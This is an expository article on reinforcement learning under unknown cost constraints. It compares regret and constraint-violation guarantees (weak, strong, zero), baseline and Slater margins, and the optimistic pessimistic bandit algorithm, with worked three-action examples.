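# Learning under unknown constraints: bounds on regret and constraint violation

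## The learning problem and the terms used to measure it

Learning under unknown constraints is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its decisions by trial and error. The learner tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost of its actions under a fixed limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that should reach its destination quickly without crossing the middle of the road. If the designers knew the effect of every manoeuvre, they could compute the best permitted way to drive before the vehicle set off. When they don't, the learner has to discover what an action costs mostly by taking it, and the limit applies even early in learning, when it has the least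 information.

The theory consists largely of theorems that bound how much reward a particular algorithm can lose while it learns and how far it can exceed the limit, given certain prior knowledge.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Learning runs for K episodes of H steps each. At every step the learner is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. Taking action a in state s at step h earns a reward and incurs a cost, each with a mean between 0 and 1, and moves the learner to state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state at each step. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π, and G(π) for its expected total cost. The task is to

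maximize R(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit. An episode's expected cost can never exceed H, so a limit of H or more would be no limit at all.

The learner knows the states, the actions, H and τ, and usually where episodes start. It does not know the transition probabilities or the mean rewards and costs. Before episode k, it uses data from earlier episodes to choose policy πₖ. After the episode, it observes the states it visited and noisy rewards and costs for only the actions it took.

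The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy with G(π) exactly equal to τ satisfies it but may still produce single episodes whose cost is far above τ.

### An example with three actions

The smallest interesting case has one state and one step, which makes it a multi-armed bandit: the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average payoffs. Let the limit be 0.5 and the actions be these:

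| Action | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| A (the known baseline) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Always playing B breaks the limit, so the best single action is A, with reward 0.4. The learner can do better by randomizing. If it plays B with probability p and A otherwise, its expected cost is 0.3 + 0.6p, which reaches the limit of 0.5 at p = 1/3. The expected reward is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. Mixing B with C instead lets the learner play B with probability 5/9, but the expected reward is only 0.556. No mixture within the limit can beat 0.6, because each action's mean reward exceeds its mean cost by at most 0.1 and the expected cost can be at most 0.5.

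Randomizing helps because the limit applies to the policy as a whole. This optimal learner takes an action with mean cost 0.9 in a third of its episodes and still complies. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this setting with a stricter one, in which each action must have a mean cost under the limit. Under that rule, the learner's best choice here would be A.

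Optimal policies need little randomization. Pacchiano and colleagues show that in a bandit problem with m constraints, some optimal policy uses at most m + 1 actions, so with one constraint it uses at most two. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, proved a similar result for problems with many states where later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In these problems, some optimal policy under m constraints uses at most m more actions than a policy that never randomizes.

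### Why planning backward from the last step fails

Without a cost limit, a planner that knows the model can work backward from the last step. It finds the best action for each state, records the state's resulting value, and then does the same for the step before. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the learner got there, a property called Bellman's principle.

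Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example. It concerns long-run averages, but the same arithmetic applies to episodes. A process starts in state x. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, regardless of the decisions made. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the decision-maker chooses between action a, which earns $10 a step, and action b, which earns $20 a step but leads to 10% of the time being spent in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

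If the process starts at y, action b is best, since 10% is under the limit. If it starts at x, action b gives 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so only action a stays within the limit. The unlucky branch uses up most of the allowance even when the process has escaped it, which leaves a limit of 5% at y.

Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by giving each state a residual limit of this sort. Planning backward still doesn't work, because the residual limit at y depends on how likely the process is to reach y and on costs elsewhere, which a backward planner has not yet determined. Residual limits can also be absurdly loose. In another of their examples, the limit applies to the expected share of time a person spends broke, and the person has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy after a win is to squander the money, because a win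 is too rare for what follows it to affect the expectation much.

The starting distribution matters for the same reason. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stress that there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, so a change in where episodes begin can mean solving the whole problem again. The same failure keeps theorists from using one standard proof of sharp bounds from unconstrained learning. That proof needs the optimal policy to remain optimal from every later step, as Liu, Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*.

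### Occupancy measures

The usual way round the difficulty is to plan the whole episode at once. The occupancy measure of a policy, qₕ(s, a), is the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step h. With rₕ and cₕ for the mean reward and cost, and sums over all steps, states and actions,

R(π) = Σ qₕ(s, a) rₕ(s, a) and G(π) = Σ qₕ(s, a) cₕ(s, a).

Both are linear in q, but in general neither is linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the probabilities at successive steps multiply. The entries of an occupancy measure cannot be negative, it must match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in a state at step h must equal the probability of arriving there from step h − 1. These conditions are also linear, so planning with a known model is a linear program, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020)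 sets out. Dividing qₕ(s, a) by the total for state s at step h turns the solution back into a policy. In the three-action example, q is the list of three action probabilities, and the calculation above solved the linear program by hand.

Linearity also makes it easy to calculate the effect of diluting a policy π with a safe policy π₀. If the learner chooses between them at random before an episode, taking π with probability p and π₀ otherwise, its expected cost is exactly pG(π) + (1 − p)G(π₀).

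### Confidence intervals, optimism and pessimism

A learner that does not know the mean rewards and costs must estimate them from the averages it has observed. Suppose it has taken action a in state s at step h on n earlier occasions. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) puts an interval of radius √(ln(HSAK/δ)/n) around each average. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the intervals for all states, actions, steps and episodes simultaneously contain the true means.

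For the three-action example with 10,000 episodes and an overall confidence of 95%, the radius is 0.38 after 100 visits, 0.19 after 400 and 0.038 after 10,000. Quadrupling the data halves the interval. Planning for more episodes widens it only slightly, because K appears only inside the logarithm. With a million episodes, the radius after 100 visits would be 0.44.

The learner still has to choose which value in the interval to plan with. Optimism means planning with the most favourable values the data allow. Optimism about rewards encourages exploration because a rarely tried action has a wide interval and so a high optimistic reward. If the action is worse than that, trying it narrows the interval. Pessimism means planning with the least favourable values, and safe learners apply it to costs.

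Suppose the learner knows the cost of A, has tried B 400 times, and has seen an average cost of exactly 0.9. The interval for B's mean cost runs from 0.71 to 1, since no mean cost exceeds 1. If the learner assumes B's mean cost is 0.71 and plays B as often as the limit then seems to allow, it plays B with probability 0.49, and its true expected cost is 0.59, which is over the limit. If it assumes a mean cost of 1 instead, it plays B with probability 2/7, and its true expected cost is 0.47.

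Pessimism slows the second learner's progress. The learner could have justified a probability of 2/7 with no data on B, and it needs nearly 1,500 visits before the upper end of the interval drops below 1.

With more than one state, pessimistic cost estimates alone do not make a policy safe. Yu and colleagues note that a policy can stay within the limit under pessimistic costs and an estimated transition model but exceed it in reality, because the true transitions lead to costly states more often than estimated. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore inflate the cost estimates further to cover errors in the transition probabilities.

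### Regret and the meaning of √K

Regret is the reward lost over all episodes compared with always playing π\*, the best policy that respects the limit:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [R(π\*) − R(πₖ)].

A learner that always plays A loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in every episode, so its regret after K episodes is 0.2K and it never improves. To guarantee learning, a regret bound has to grow more slowly than K, and the typical rate is √K. This rate comes from how the intervals shrink. Suppose an optimistic learner loses at most about the current radius each time it plays an action, which is roughly 1/√n on the nth visit. Adding 1/√n from n = 1 to K gives less than 2√K. The average loss per episode is then under 2/√K, which is 0.02 after 10,000 episodes and 0.002 after a million. The average approaches zero as K grows, but the bound does not rule out an occasional bad episode late in the run.

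Inverting the same arithmetic gives the number of episodes a learner needs to reach a given average loss. An average loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, so halving the loss quadruples the number of episodes. Liu, Li and Yang state their results in this form.

Regret can be negative. The learner above that played B with probability 0.49 earned about 0.69 per episode, more than the optimum of 0.6, by exceeding the limit. Efroni and colleagues flag this possibility, and because of it a regret bound means little without a bound on violation beside it. (There are several ways to add up violations, and they differ a good deal in strength.)

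Most bounds hold "with high probability", meaning with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run of learning. In an unlucky run, the data are misleading and the bound may not hold. The expectation in G(π), by contrast, averages over chance within a single episode. If a guarantee with δ = 0.05 says that every policy respects the limit, there is still up to a 5% chance that some policy in the run does not. Even when every policy does, individual episodes may still exceed τ.

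Theorists write bounds in Õ notation, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and use Ω for a lower bound, a loss that no algorithm can avoid. The omitted constants can be very large. One term in the pessimistic correction of Yu and colleagues is 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by roughly the number of visits. With 10 steps (H) and 20 states (S), 10⁴H²S² is 400 million.

### The baseline margin and the Slater margin

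In the first episode the learner has no data, so intervals cannot keep it safe. A learner that must respect the limit from the start needs a baseline policy π₀ that someone already knows to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish how safe this baseline is from how safe any policy could be. With a single limit, their two quantities are

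d = τ − G(π₀) and ρ = max over all π of τ − G(π).

The first, d, is the baseline margin. If the learner has only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, that bound replaces G(π₀). The second, ρ, is the Slater margin, named after Slater's condition in convex optimization, which here requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. The two margins always satisfy 0 < d ≤ ρ. The learner knows d but usually does not know ρ.

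In the example, d = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The learner attains ρ = 0.5 by always playing C. C earns nothing, so the policy with the widest margin can be a poor choice.

The baseline margin d determines how fast a cautious learner can explore. Before any data, the learner can assume only that B costs at most 1, so when it mixes B with A, it may play B with probability at most 0.2/0.7 = 2/7. If the baseline cost were 0.48, with d = 0.02, that limit would fall to 0.02/0.52, or one episode in 26. This is why bounds for safe learners often contain a factor 1/d or 1/ρ, which are 5 and 2 in the original example. Both margins can be as large as H, so a margin of 0.2 is large in a one-step problem and small in a hundred-step one. Zuo and Stradi divide by the episode length before comparing the two settings.

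### Other letters for the same quantities

Papers differ in their notation and in whether the constraint sets an upper or a lower limit. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), for instance, a utility has to stay above a floor b.

| Work | Episodes and steps (K, H) | Limit (τ) | Baseline margin (d) | Slater margin (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and Stradi | T, L | α | d | ρ |
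| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | K, H | τ | τ − c⁰ | – |
| Yu and colleagues | K, H | C̄ | C̄ − C̄_b | – |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | T rounds (K counts actions) | τ | τ − c₀ | – |
| Liu, Li and Yang | K, H | b | – | ζ |
| *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* | K, H | b, as a floor | – | γ, the margin of some policy, not necessarily the largest |

Tercan and Ozay use ρ for the occupancy measure, while Efroni and colleagues use it for the difference in reward between the optimum and a strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin. For action C in the example, this ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, where 0.5 is the Slater margin.

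## Choosing which safety guarantee to ask for

A learner that is still learning the costs of its actions may play a policy whose expected cost is over the limit. The excess in episode k is G(πₖ) − τ, which is positive when the policy is unsafe and negative when its expected cost is below the limit. Three guarantees about these excesses are common, and the choice among them largely determines which algorithms are available and how much the designer must know in advance.

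| Guarantee | Formula | What the learner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Small weak violation | Σₖ [G(πₖ) − τ] is small | Break the limit often, provided that safer episodes make up for it |
| Small strong violation | Σₖ max{0, G(πₖ) − τ} is small | Break the limit up to a total that no amount of later caution reduces |
| Zero violation | With probability at least 1 − δ, G(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k | Play only safe policies, starting with the first episode |

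"Small" usually means growing more slowly than K, so that the violation per episode tends to zero. If there are several limits, Efroni and colleagues compute the sum separately for each and take the largest. They also point out that a bound on strong violation implies the same bound on weak violation, while the reverse is false. (A finer measure, step-wise violation, adds up the positive excesses at individual steps, as in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026).)

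Papers use the same names for different guarantees. Yu and colleagues call weak violation "soft" and strong violation "hard", and *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) likewise uses "hard constraint violation" for the strong kind. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, use "soft" for a bound on strong violation and "hard" for zero violation. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use "hard" for both bounds on strong violation and zero violation. The "bounded constraint violation" of Liu and colleagues is a weak measure, because they sum all the excesses, including negative ones, before taking the positive part. It is safer to check the formula than the name, since negative excesses can offset positive ones unless the maximum with zero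 is taken inside the sum.

### Error cancellation

In the three-action example the limit is 0.5, and each episode of A counts 0.3 toward it and each episode of B counts 0.9. Suppose a learner plays A in 600 episodes and B in 300. Each episode of B is 0.4 over the limit and each episode of A is 0.2 under it, so the weak violation is 300 × 0.4 − 600 × 0.2 = 0. The strong violation is 300 × 0.4 = 120. A third of the episodes were far over the limit, but the weak violation is the same as if none had been. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation.

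Gains and shortfalls in reward cancel in the same way. B earns 0.4 more than the optimum of 0.6 and A earns 0.2 less, so the learner's regret is 600 × 0.2 − 300 × 0.4 = 0. Strong regret, which counts only the shortfalls, is 120. The table compares this learner with two others.

| Policies over 900 episodes | Weak violation | Strong violation | Regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in 300 episodes, A in 600 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
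| The optimal mixture of A and B in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in every episode | −180 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Someone who saw only the weak violation and the ordinary regret could not tell the top row from the middle one.

Strong regret matters only if some episodes are unsafe. A safe policy cannot earn more than π\*, so the two kinds of regret are equal when every policy is safe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, remark that in practice one might want the strong measure for violations of the limit and the ordinary one for reward.

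The order of the episodes matters too. If the learner cycles through B, A, A, its running weak violation never rises above 0.4. If it plays all 300 episodes of B first, the running total climbs to 120 before it falls back to zero. Efroni and colleagues prove their weak bounds for every intermediate number of episodes, which limits how high the running total can climb. These bounds still allow a learner to play 600 episodes of A first, which brings the total down to −120, and then play B 300 times in a row without the total rising above zero.

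Cancellation happens in practice. Many algorithms adjust how heavily they penalize unsafe behavior as they learn, and their policies tend to swing between being too cautious and exceeding the safety limit. Müller and colleagues ran one such algorithm on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, designed so that reward and safety conflicted. The average errors shrank, but individual policies kept breaking the limit throughout the run. The algorithm did better on the weak measures than a modified version they had designed to damp the swings, but worse on the strong measures.

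### From a total to a number of unsafe episodes

A bound on strong violation also limits how many episodes can exceed the constraint's limit by a given amount. Suppose the strong violation over K episodes is at most Kᵃ, for some a below 1. Every episode that exceeds the limit by ε or more adds at least ε to the sum, and no episode subtracts from it, so there can be at most Kᵃ/ε such episodes. Their share of all episodes is at most Kᵃ⁻¹/ε, which tends to zero as K grows. A bound on weak violation doesn't limit their number in this way. The learner in the example could repeat its 900 episodes forever with a weak violation of zero, even though a third of them exceed the limit by 0.4.

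How useful the count is depends heavily on a. Take ε = 0.1 and ignore constants. If strong violation grows as √K, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes exceed the limit by 0.1, and at most 10,000 of a million, so the share falls from 10% to 1%. The algorithm that Müller and colleagues propose has a bound of order K^0.93. At that rate Kᵃ/ε is larger than K itself until K reaches roughly 10¹⁴, and before then the bound does not exclude the possibility that every episode is 0.1 over. (Their simulations went much better than the theorem requires.)

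The count also leaves out episodes that exceed the limit by less than ε, which might be nearly all episodes. Müller and colleagues deal with this by running the same algorithm with the limit lowered from τ to τ − ε. Any policy over the true limit then exceeds the lowered one by more than ε, so at most Kᵃ/ε episodes are unsafe by any amount.

They choose ε of order K^((a−1)/2). In the example, when the limit is lowered to 0.5 − ε, for ε up to 0.2, the best mixture of A and B earns 0.6 − ε, so the learner loses ε per episode and Kε in total. A larger ε means fewer unsafe episodes but more lost reward. The chosen value makes Kᵃ/ε and Kε both of order K^((a+1)/2).

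For a = 1/2 this gives the following figures, again without constants:

| Episodes (K) | Reduction of the limit (ε) | Unsafe episodes, at most | Reward lost to the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 (3.2%) | 31,600 |

So an existing algorithm can achieve strict safety in most episodes, but its regret then grows as K^(3/4), when it might have grown as √K. Some policy must also be able to meet the lowered limit, which requires ε to be no larger than the Slater margin ρ.

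The reduction can also change over time. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) start with a large reduction and shrink it in proportion to k^(−1/6), where k is the number of the episode. Their strong violation grows only logarithmically with K, and so does the number of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed ε. This lowers the reward, and their bound on strong regret is of order K^(5/6), or 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √K.

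### When offsetting is acceptable

Weak violation is the right measure when only the total matters. Stradi and colleagues give the example of agents that bid in advertising auctions and must not use up their budget. If the advertiser cares about spending over the whole month, underspending on one day offsets overspending on another. The same holds for a load that matters only on average, such as a building's energy use under a yearly allowance. Weak violation fits less well if bidding has to stop when the money runs out. That problem is known as bandits with knapsacks, and Efroni and colleagues distinguish it from their own, in which learning continues for all K episodes however much has been consumed.

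A weak bound can also be enough when the learner trains in a simulator. The designer can deploy a policy drawn at random from all the policies the learner played, and a weak bound controls the expected cost of that draw. Drawing from the 900 episodes above gives B with probability 1/3 and A otherwise, which is the optimal mixture. The unsafe episodes happened only in simulation, so nobody needs to offset them.

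Extra caution later does not always offset an earlier violation. Crashes are the standard example, and Müller and colleagues observe that driving too carefully in the next episode does not make up for having hit a wall. Zuo and colleagues give two less familiar examples. In a power grid, each violation puts mechanical or thermal stress on equipment, and the stress accumulates. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

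These two cases need different guarantees, although Zuo and colleagues use both to argue for strong violation. If the stress on a transformer is roughly proportional to the excess, strong violation measures it directly. For the patient under anaesthesia, strong violation is too lenient because it counts only the total excess. A hundred episodes that are each 0.01 over give a strong violation of 1, and so does a single episode that is 1 over. The designer needs zero violation when even one bad episode is too many, as Yu and colleagues argue is the case in autonomous driving and health care.

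### Expected cost and what happens in an episode

Even zero violation limits only the expected cost, so the optimal mixture in the example counts as safe in every episode.

Suppose that the cost of an episode is 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, so a limit of 0.5 allows a crash in half of the episodes on average. Over 900 episodes, the optimal mixture has zero violation and an expected 450 crashes. The learner that played B 300 times and A 600 times has a strong violation of 120, but its expected number of crashes is also 300 × 0.9 + 600 × 0.3 = 450. The only difference is that the mixture chooses between A and B with a weighted coin toss before each episode, while the learner follows a schedule. The mixture has zero violation because all three guarantees use a policy's expected cost, averaged over the coin toss.

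Some algorithms depend on this. S-OPS, introduced by Stradi and colleagues and later given a tighter analysis by Zuo and Stradi, tries policies that it cannot yet certify as safe. It computes a pessimistic upper bound w on the expected cost of such a policy. If w is over the limit, it chooses the baseline for the coming episode with probability (w − τ)/(w − τ + d), and otherwise plays the uncertified policy for the whole episode. At the start of the three-action example, with B as the candidate, this rule again gives B a probability of 2/7. The learner's expected cost is within the limit, so the episode counts as safe under the theorem, even though a passenger in an episode where B is chosen is exposed to B's full expected cost.

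This may be acceptable to an operator who is responsible for the average over a large fleet, but it is harder to defend if each episode involves a different patient.

The natural remedy is to set τ to a crash probability that is acceptable in every episode, say 0.001. An algorithm with zero violation over 10,000 episodes could then still have 10 crashes in expectation. Algorithms that need a strictly safe baseline cannot use a limit of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can have an expected cost below zero. Yu and colleagues note that their assumptions require a positive limit for this reason.

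A very low limit τ also weakens regret bounds. The baseline margin d cannot exceed τ, so with τ = 0.001 the factor 1/d in a regret bound is at least 1,000. In a one-step problem, where a learner can lose at most 1 per episode, regret over K episodes is at most K. With this τ, a bound of √K/d is larger than K whenever K is below a million.

### Why safety from the first episode needs prior knowledge

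Zero violation is impossible for a learner that starts with no information about costs, even if safe policies exist. One can show this by comparing two environments that the learner cannot yet tell apart.

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5 and there are two actions, X and Y. In environment 1, X has cost 1 and Y has cost 0.2. In environment 2, the costs are swapped. Each environment has a safe policy, which is to always play the action with cost 0.2. But before the first episode the learner has no data, so it must play X with the same probability p in both environments. Its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8p in environment 1 and 1 − 0.8p in environment 2. These add up to 1.2, so at least one is 0.6 or more, and no value of p is safe in both environments.

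Choosing p itself at random does not help, because the learner's first policy would be unsafe with probability at least one half in at least one of the environments, far above any useful δ. Telling the learner the Slater margin would not help either, because the margin is 0.3 in both environments.

Müller and colleagues treat this impossibility as a limitation of the model, which no choice of algorithm can remove without further assumptions.

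Knowing a safe policy removes the difficulty in the first episode, but the learner may still be unable to learn anything. Suppose the learner knows a baseline action with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5, which is exactly the limit. A second action has a reward of 1 and a cost of either 0.1 or 0.9. If the cost is 0.9, playing the second action with any positive probability takes the expected cost over the limit. To be safe in both cases, the learner must never play it, and so never discovers its cost. If that cost is 0.1, the learner loses 0.6 in reward in every episode.

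Bernasconi and colleagues proved that, in decision problems with a tree structure, a learner that guarantees safety in every round has, in general, regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the slides for their conference talk, they attribute this failure to the case in which the known policy lies exactly on the limit. If it lies below the limit by a margin λ, they obtain regret of order √K/λ, because the margin gives the learner room to experiment.

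Algorithms that guarantee zero violation therefore usually assume a baseline policy that satisfies the constraints by a known, positive margin. Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption mild because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. That is plausible for an advertiser, who can decline to bid, but less so for a vehicle already at speed or a patient already under anaesthesia. In those cases doing nothing is itself risky, and someone has to establish how far the chosen baseline stays within the limits.

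### What each kind of knowledge allows

The table gives the guarantees for different kinds of prior knowledge. It shows only how they depend on K and the margins, and omits logarithms.

| Known in advance | Violation | Regret | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit | Strong, √K | √K | Efroni and colleagues |
| Some policy is strictly below the limit | Strong, 1/ρ⁴ for any K | √K/min{ρ, ρ²} + 1/ρ⁴ | Stradi and colleagues |
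| The size of a margin d, but no policy that has it | Weak, constant in K | √K/d | Liu and colleagues |
| The size of a margin, but no policy that has it | Strong, nearly constant in K | K^(5/6), strong | Zuo and colleagues |
| A policy exactly on the limit | Zero | Proportional to K in general | Bernasconi and colleagues |
| A policy below the limit by d | Zero | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | Zuo and Stradi |

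Zuo and colleagues' method does not require a known safe policy, but the designer still has to supply the Slater gap, the margin by which the unknown safe policy satisfies the constraint. The algorithm uses this gap to set the range of the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint.

Stradi and colleagues keep strong violation constant without knowing the size of the margin. Their algorithm first searches for a strictly safe policy, using one procedure to pick policies that reduce violation and another to pick the constraint that those policies violate most. The number of episodes this search takes does not depend on K. The algorithm then runs S-OPS with the policy it has found as the baseline. With high probability, all the unsafe episodes occur during the search, so a designer knows when to supervise the system closely or run it in a simulator.

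Knowing the margin mainly reduces the computation Liu and colleagues need, because their algorithm for this case does not have to solve a linear program before every episode. It gives Zuo and colleagues a guarantee about the current policy late in learning, where many other methods have one only for an average of past policies.

A constant bound can still be large. The 1/ρ⁴ factor in Stradi and colleagues' bound is 16 when ρ is 0.5 and 10,000 when ρ is 0.1. If all other factors were equal, a strong violation that grows as √K would stay below 10,000 for the first hundred million episodes. The guarantee in the top row may well be better for a system running for a few thousand episodes with a narrow margin, even though it looks weaker.

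With a known safe policy, the baseline margin d matters much less than in older bounds of order √K/d. For d = 0.02, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, the older form gives 50,000, while the bound of Zuo and Stradi gives 2,000 + 100. A designer can therefore start from a baseline that is only just safe, provided that much safer policies exist for the learner to find. This result and those of Stradi and colleagues allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes but require costs to follow a fixed distribution. If that distribution changes, a policy the learner certified as safe may become unsafe.

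## One-step problems: bandits with an unknown cost limit

In a bandit with costs, each episode is a single round and there are no transition probabilities to learn. Only the basic difficulty of safe exploration remains. The learner has to take an action to get the data it needs to show that the action is safe.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Pacchiano and colleagues propose an algorithm called the optimistic pessimistic bandit (OPB). It needs a baseline action with a known cost, which lies under the limit by the margin d. With A actions (here the number of actions, not the action of that name), each round has four steps:

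1. For every action taken n times so far, compute the radius β = √(2 ln(4AK/δ)/n).
2. Form an upper estimate of its reward, the observed average plus αβ, where α is greater than 1.
3. Form an upper estimate of its cost, the observed average plus β. The baseline keeps its known cost.
4. Among all mixtures of actions whose upper estimate of cost is at most τ, choose the one with the highest upper estimate of reward, and draw an action from it.

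The learner can solve the linear program in step 4 without LP software by checking every action and every pair, because some solution uses at most two actions. For a pair with upper cost estimates u₁ < τ < u₂, the learner plays the second action with probability (τ − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁). For A and B before any data, this probability is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 again.

As long as the intervals hold, every mixture that passes the test in step 4 is safe. The baseline always passes, so the learner always has something to play.

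### Why the reward bonus is inflated

Without a cost limit, α = 1 would be enough. The usual proof shows that the optimistic reward estimate for the learner's chosen policy is at least as high as the optimal policy's true reward. The learner's regret in each round is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates its chosen policy's reward, which shrinks with more data.

With a cost limit, this argument can fail because the best mixture may not be certified yet. Before trying B, the learner knows only that B's mean reward and cost are at most 1. Even if B's mean reward were 1, the best certified mixture that includes B would earn only 2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 0.4 = 0.571, which is less than the true optimum of 0.6. If there is also a fourth action that the learner already knows has a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.5, a learner with ordinary optimism plays that action forever, never tries B,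 and loses 0.02 in every round.

OPB avoids this by setting α = 1 + 2/d, which is 11 in the example. The inflated estimate of B's reward can be well above 1, even though no mean reward exceeds 1. A factor of about 1/d is enough for the following reason.

Let w be the average radius β over the actions that the optimal mixture π\* plays. Its true cost is at most τ. The observed averages may be too high by w, and the learner adds another w, so its upper estimate is at most τ + 2w. Dilute π\* with the baseline, playing π\* with probability γ = d/(d + 2w). The upper estimate of the diluted policy's cost is then at most

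(τ − d) + γ(d + 2w) = τ,

so the learner can certify it. Its optimistic reward is at least γ[R(π\*) + (α − 1)w], even if the baseline earns nothing. Since α − 1 = 2/d and R(π\*) is at most 1,

γ[R(π\*) + 2w/d] ≥ γ R(π\*)(1 + 2w/d) = R(π\*).

So some certified policy always looks at least as good as the optimum, and OPB picks a policy that looks at least as good as that one. Dilution shrinks the apparent reward by a factor of 1 + 2w/d, and the extra bonus makes up for it.

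In each round the learner loses at most α + 1 times the average radius of the policy it plays, so adding up these radii bounds the regret. For a single action taken n times, the radii add up to a multiple of √n. The total over all actions is largest when the learner takes them equally often, which gives a multiple of √(AK). Multiplying by α + 1 = 2 + 2/d gives a regret bound of order √(AK)/d, up to logarithmic factors.

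### A run on the three-action example

The table applies OPB to the example, with ten million rounds and δ = 0.05. It assumes that the observed averages equal the true means, that the learner knows A's reward as well as its cost, and that it has tried B and C equally often. Upper estimates of cost are capped at 1.

| Tries of B and of C | Radius β | Policy chosen | True expected cost | True expected reward |
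|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | B 29%, A 71% | 0.471 | 0.571 |
| 1,000 | 0.208 | B 37%, C 63% | 0.332 | 0.369 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | B 48%, C 52% | 0.434 | 0.483 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | B 53%, C 47% | 0.479 | 0.532 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | B 33%, A 67% | 0.498 | 0.598 |

(At the start B and C look identical, and the first row breaks the tie in favor of B.)

The expected cost is within the limit of 0.5 in every row, but after 1,000 tries the learner earns less than it would by always playing A, because it mostly plays C, which earns nothing. It chooses C because C's inflated reward estimate is 11 × 0.208 = 2.29 and its low cost leaves more room for B. The learner returns to A only after about a million tries of each action. With α = 1, it would have preferred A to C after 1,000 tries. The inflation protects against cases like the one with the fourth action, but in this example it mostly causes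 needless exploration.

For this run, the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues bounds the regret by about 2 million, which is also the regret of playing A in all ten million rounds. The run in the table would have far less regret, but the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer OPB to the baseline over any shorter horizon.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, reduce the inflation. The derivation above assumed that the baseline might have zero reward. If the baseline has a known reward r₀, diluting a policy with it loses less reward, and α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d is enough. The factor 1/d in the regret becomes (1 − r₀)/d. In the example, this factor falls from 5 to 3 and α from 11 to 7.

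The learner doesn't need to know the baseline's cost, as long as it knows that the baseline is strictly safe. It plays only the baseline until it has measured the margin to within a factor of about two. By the bounds in the original paper, this takes between roughly 6,000 and 26,000 rounds in this example, and the number grows as 1/d².

### When every action must be safe

OPB limits only the expected cost of a mixture. Under the stricter rule that every action taken must have a mean cost within the limit, a learner in an ordinary bandit cannot explore beyond the baseline, because it can learn about another action only by taking it, and taking it even once may break the limit.

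The rule becomes workable when actions resemble one another in a known way. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of features, such as the doses of several drugs, and its mean reward and mean cost are weighted sums of these features with unknown weights, so trying one action gives information about others. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett also assume that the learner can take any action on the straight line between the baseline and another available action. It can then move 2/7 of the way from the baseline doses toward a new combination of drugs, instead of playing the new combination with probability 2/7. The algebra is the same as for mixtures, with the same inflated bonus, and the regret again grows as √K. But patients are better protected, because every patient gets a treatment whose mean cost is within the limit, whereas a mixture gives some patients the risky treatment at random.

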